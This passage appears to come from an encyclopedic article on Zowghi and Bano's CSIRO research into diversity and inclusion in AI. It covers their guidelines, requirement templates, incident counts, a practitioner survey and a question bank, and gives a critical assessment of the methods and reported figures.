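Zowghi and da Rimini drew the 46 guidelines from published research, official reports and conversations with specialists, and revised them after comments from the think tank and an industry organisation. They do not claim the list is complete. Some of the advice can conflict. For example, they want developers to collect users' age and gender identity to check for bias, but also to give users choices about their privacy.

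In *AI for All*, Bano, Zowghi and colleagues (2023) argued that such guidelines are hard to apply as they stand because some are circular, some are too vague or too narrow, and some don't account for a project's limited resources. So they tried to turn the guidelines into requirements. They combined the 46 guidelines with 45 challenges from a review of 48 academic papers, removed duplicates and arrived at 23 themes. They then designed a template for "user stories", a format many software teams already use to record who wants something, what they want and why.

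A user story counts as a diversity and inclusion requirement only if it refers to a protected attribute, such as religion or disability, in describing either the person or what the system does. The attribute doesn't have to belong to a minority, because the researchers want to include every point of view. The story must also concern something the project's owner controls, since a start-up, for example, can't set national education policy.

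Four experts in requirements, AI and diversity tried the template on two example systems. One used face recognition to open an office door and log working hours, and the other was a voice assistant for medical staff. One of their requirements for the voice assistant was, in substance:

> As a health worker with a stammer, I want the assistant to carry out my spoken instructions correctly, so that my stammer doesn't cause errors.

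This requirement is more useful to a developer than a general accessibility guideline. The developer can record people who stammer, play the recordings to the assistant and count its mistakes, but would still have to ask how many are acceptable, because the requirement doesn't give a number.

The experts' list for the office system contains a possible conflict of the kind CARL was meant to find. An employee who smokes wants the system to allow for breaks outside, while a manager wants detailed reports on the team's movements during working hours. The template makes both wishes explicit, but somebody still has to decide between them.

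The researchers also gave the themes and template to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. For the office system, GPT-4 mostly listed familiar attributes such as race, gender and disability, while the experts also thought of delivery workers carrying large boxes and firefighters in heavy uniforms. For the medical assistant, GPT-4 covered culture and religion more broadly, while the experts gave more concrete detail about accents, illness and noisy wards. Bano and colleagues concluded that a model can add breadth but lacks the depth of real experience.

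The researchers based this comparison on their own reading of two sets of examples and did not score either set. They did not consult any firefighters or delivery workers, so the experts must often have been imagining other people's needs too. The authors acknowledge that their method relies heavily on the engineer's skill and ethical sensibility, and that their themes come only from published work.

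### Counting incidents and asking practitioners

To find out how often AI failures involve diversity and inclusion, Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in a second paper called *AI for All*, read reports in two public databases. They covered all 551 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and the first 310 of 575 in a similar collection called AIAAIC. They sorted the reports with a decision tree of four questions:

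1. Did the incident affect any people, directly or indirectly? If not, it is unrelated to diversity and inclusion.
2. Does the report explicitly mention an attribute such as race, age or disability? If so, the incident is related.
3. If not, did it involve bias, unfairness or discrimination? If so, the researchers need more information.
4. If not, does anything hint at an attribute, such as a victim's name that suggests a religion? If so, they again need more information. Otherwise the incident is unrelated.

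A 2016 beauty contest in which the judging software chose mostly white winners counts as related at the second question. When the International Baccalaureate replaced its final exams with calculated scores during the pandemic, students and teachers complained of unfairness. The report mentions no attribute, so that incident needs more information.

| Database | Incidents | Related | Unrelated | More information needed |
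|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 551 | 189 (34.3%) | 282 (51.2%) | 80 (14.5%) |
| AIAAIC | 310 | 144 (46.5%) | 116 (37.4%) | 50 (16.1%) |

Race was the most common attribute in both databases, with 78 incidents in the first and 62 in the second. Shams and colleagues summarise their result as "almost half", but this is accurate only for AIAAIC. The share across both databases is about 39%, if no incident appears twice.

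The authors warn that the databases are incomplete and may over-represent some sectors or regions, and that their sorting depended on personal judgement. When a second researcher independently sorted the first 100 incidents, the two disagreed on 26, which they settled by discussion. Seven outside participants then sorted ten incidents, and all seven agreed with the researchers on only three.

The second question is also broad. Taken literally, it covers any harmful incident whose report mentions the victim's age, even if age had nothing to do with the harm. The percentages are therefore better evidence of how often reports mention these attributes than of how often a lack of inclusion causes harm.

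CSIRO's *Solutions-led science recognised among 2026 Eureka Prize finalists* (2026) goes further and attributes "up to 47 per cent" of all documented AI incidents to failures of diversity and inclusion. If CSIRO took the figure from this study, it rounded the number up and applied a result from part of one database to every documented incident.

For *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025) surveyed 61 AI practitioners, mostly developers, about how their organisations address diversity and inclusion. The survey was anonymous and ran online between October and December 2024. Most respondents (87%) thought that diverse data reduces bias, but only 41% said their organisation audited its data for bias. While 59% said their organisation considered diversity and inclusion before and during development, 41% said it did so after release. Only 18% reported fully implemented policies,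 and 54% named a lack of clear guidelines as a challenge.

Anonymising data was the most common approach to making it diverse and inclusive, at 62%. Malik and colleagues point out that this protects privacy but can hide the details an organisation needs to detect bias. For example, a clinic that deletes its patients' ages can't check whether its booking system fails older people.

The researchers found respondents through professional networks, mailing lists and social media, so the sample was not random. About 70% of respondents identified as Asian, and just over half had five years' experience or less. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the results for smaller groups mean very little. For example, the researchers report that men made up 67% of those who saw little or no benefit in diverse teams, but that group had only about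 six people, and men also made up 67% of the whole sample.

### A question bank with simulated reviewers

Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2025), in *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity*, offered AI teams 253 questions for checking their own work. The questions include whether people can opt out of having their data used to train a model and whether the team has a procedure for updating its system when the law changes.

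The researchers wrote 128 questions and had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, write another 230 from the same guidelines. They merged the two sets, then removed duplicates and questions that asked only for opinions, which left 223. Finally, they added 15 based on challenges in the research literature and 15 from an existing question bank on responsible AI. Of the final 253 questions, 92 are about the development process.

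The researchers had GPT-4o generate 70 personas to review the questions, instead of asking real practitioners. There were five personas for each of 14 jobs, and they varied in age, gender, ethnicity and seniority. GPT-4o had first suggested 25 jobs, but some, such as "diversity and inclusion data scientist", turned out not to exist. GPT-4o then answered five questions about the question bank in the role of each persona. The answers were favourable, and led the researchers to reword seven questions in the bank.

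Shams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet tried the question bank on a real AI project, and that simulated feedback may miss complications that arise in real projects. They defend simulation as a low-effort way to find unclear wording before real people see the questions. That is a reasonable use of simulation, but the results are weak evidence that the question bank works. GPT-4o wrote many of the questions, invented the reviewers and wrote their reviews, so the 70 favourable answers are closer to one opinion than to 70. The invented reviewers also all worked in AI, so they did not include the people an AI system might harm.

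The team had already warned in its 2023 paper that GPT-4 lacks the depth of lived experience. In *AI bias isn't just an error in the algorithm*, Bano and Zowghi (2026) describe a 2025 study in which they gave GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot a simulated recruitment exercise with 300 candidate profiles for four software jobs. Both models favoured male profiles, especially for senior roles, and pictured their preferred candidates as younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Asking a model for varied personas may not change the assumptions behind their answers, even though it changes their descriptions.

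The journal *AI and Ethics* has since accepted an article on the question bank. *A Question Bank to Assess Inclusive AI* (2026), a supplement to the article by Shams, Zowghi and Bano, contains a sample of 25 questions. Anyone who wants the other 228 has to ask Zowghi or Bano, which makes independent testing harder. Shams has moved to Monash University.

### Use by companies and governments

The team has also worked directly with companies. According to CSIRO's *D&I in AI*, the team held a workshop with the recruitment company SEEK to adapt the guidelines to SEEK's own uses of AI. This method is called co-design because the people who will apply the guidelines help write them. The team planned a similar workshop with the ABC, Australia's national broadcaster, and began working with an insurance company. CSIRO (2024) reported that Zowghi was evaluating the guidelines with businesses and Champions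 of Change, a coalition of leaders who promote gender equality. CSIRO doesn't say what SEEK changed after the workshop or whether SEEK's hiring tools became fairer.

Zowghi and Bano have also tried to build a research community around diversity and inclusion in AI. According to CSIRO's *Community Building*, they organised a symposium in October 2023, with talks on topics from gender bias in recruitment to chatbot design, and edited a collection of journal articles.

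The team's influence on government is harder to establish. The Australian Museum's *2026 Eureka Prizes finalists* (2026) describes the team's work as "informing government policies and industry practices", and CSIRO makes a similar claim in its profile of Bano, but neither source names a policy or describes a change to one.

The Australian Museum runs the Eureka Prizes, which are among Australia's best-known science awards. In 2026 it chose Zowghi and Bano as finalists for the UNSW Eureka Prize for Societal Impact in Science, but the museum's *Research & Innovation* (2026) shows that the prize went to the OurFutures Vaping Program, a set of online lessons for teenagers. In a trial in 40 schools, those lessons cut the odds of vaping by 65% after a year. Zowghi's team has studied what practitioners think and which incidents people report, but these studies don't measure whether the team's guidelines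 or questions make an AI system fairer.

### Her views and position in 2026

In 2022 Zowghi hoped that AI would one day be fair enough for people to learn about inclusion from it. Her article with Bano, which CSIRO republished from *The Conversation* on 20 August 2026, is mostly about the people who build AI. Bano and Zowghi argue that people decide which data to collect, how to label them and how much risk to accept long before a model produces anything. Rebalancing the data or adjusting the output helps, but they think much of the bias comes from outside the model. They want engineers to learn some social science, affected groups to take a real part in development, and companies to make someone accountable for monitoring systems in use.

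They also warn that a system can look fair on each attribute separately and still disadvantage people who combine several. Suppose a hiring tool receives 100 applications from each of four groups and shortlists these numbers:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 | 40 |
| Men | 40 | 60 |

Women and men each have a 50% chance of making the shortlist, and so do younger and older applicants. Yet an older woman's chance is 40%, compared with 60% for an older man. A company would have to compare all four combinations of gender and age to notice. Five attributes with two values each would produce 32 groups, many of which might be too small to compare reliably. Zowghi and da Rimini had mentioned in 2023 that development teams must decide how to handle these shrinking groups.

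CSIRO still presented Zowghi as one of its researchers in August 2026, but its web pages differ on who leads the team. Zowghi's profile names her as the leader, and the staff page lists her as lead and Bano as co-lead. Bano's profile, which mentions the 2026 prize, gives her title as "Science Team Lead". The staff page is probably older than Bano's profile, because it lists her as a senior research scientist, while her profile lists her as a principal research scientist, which is a higher rank. Bano may have taken over since then, or the two may share the leadership.
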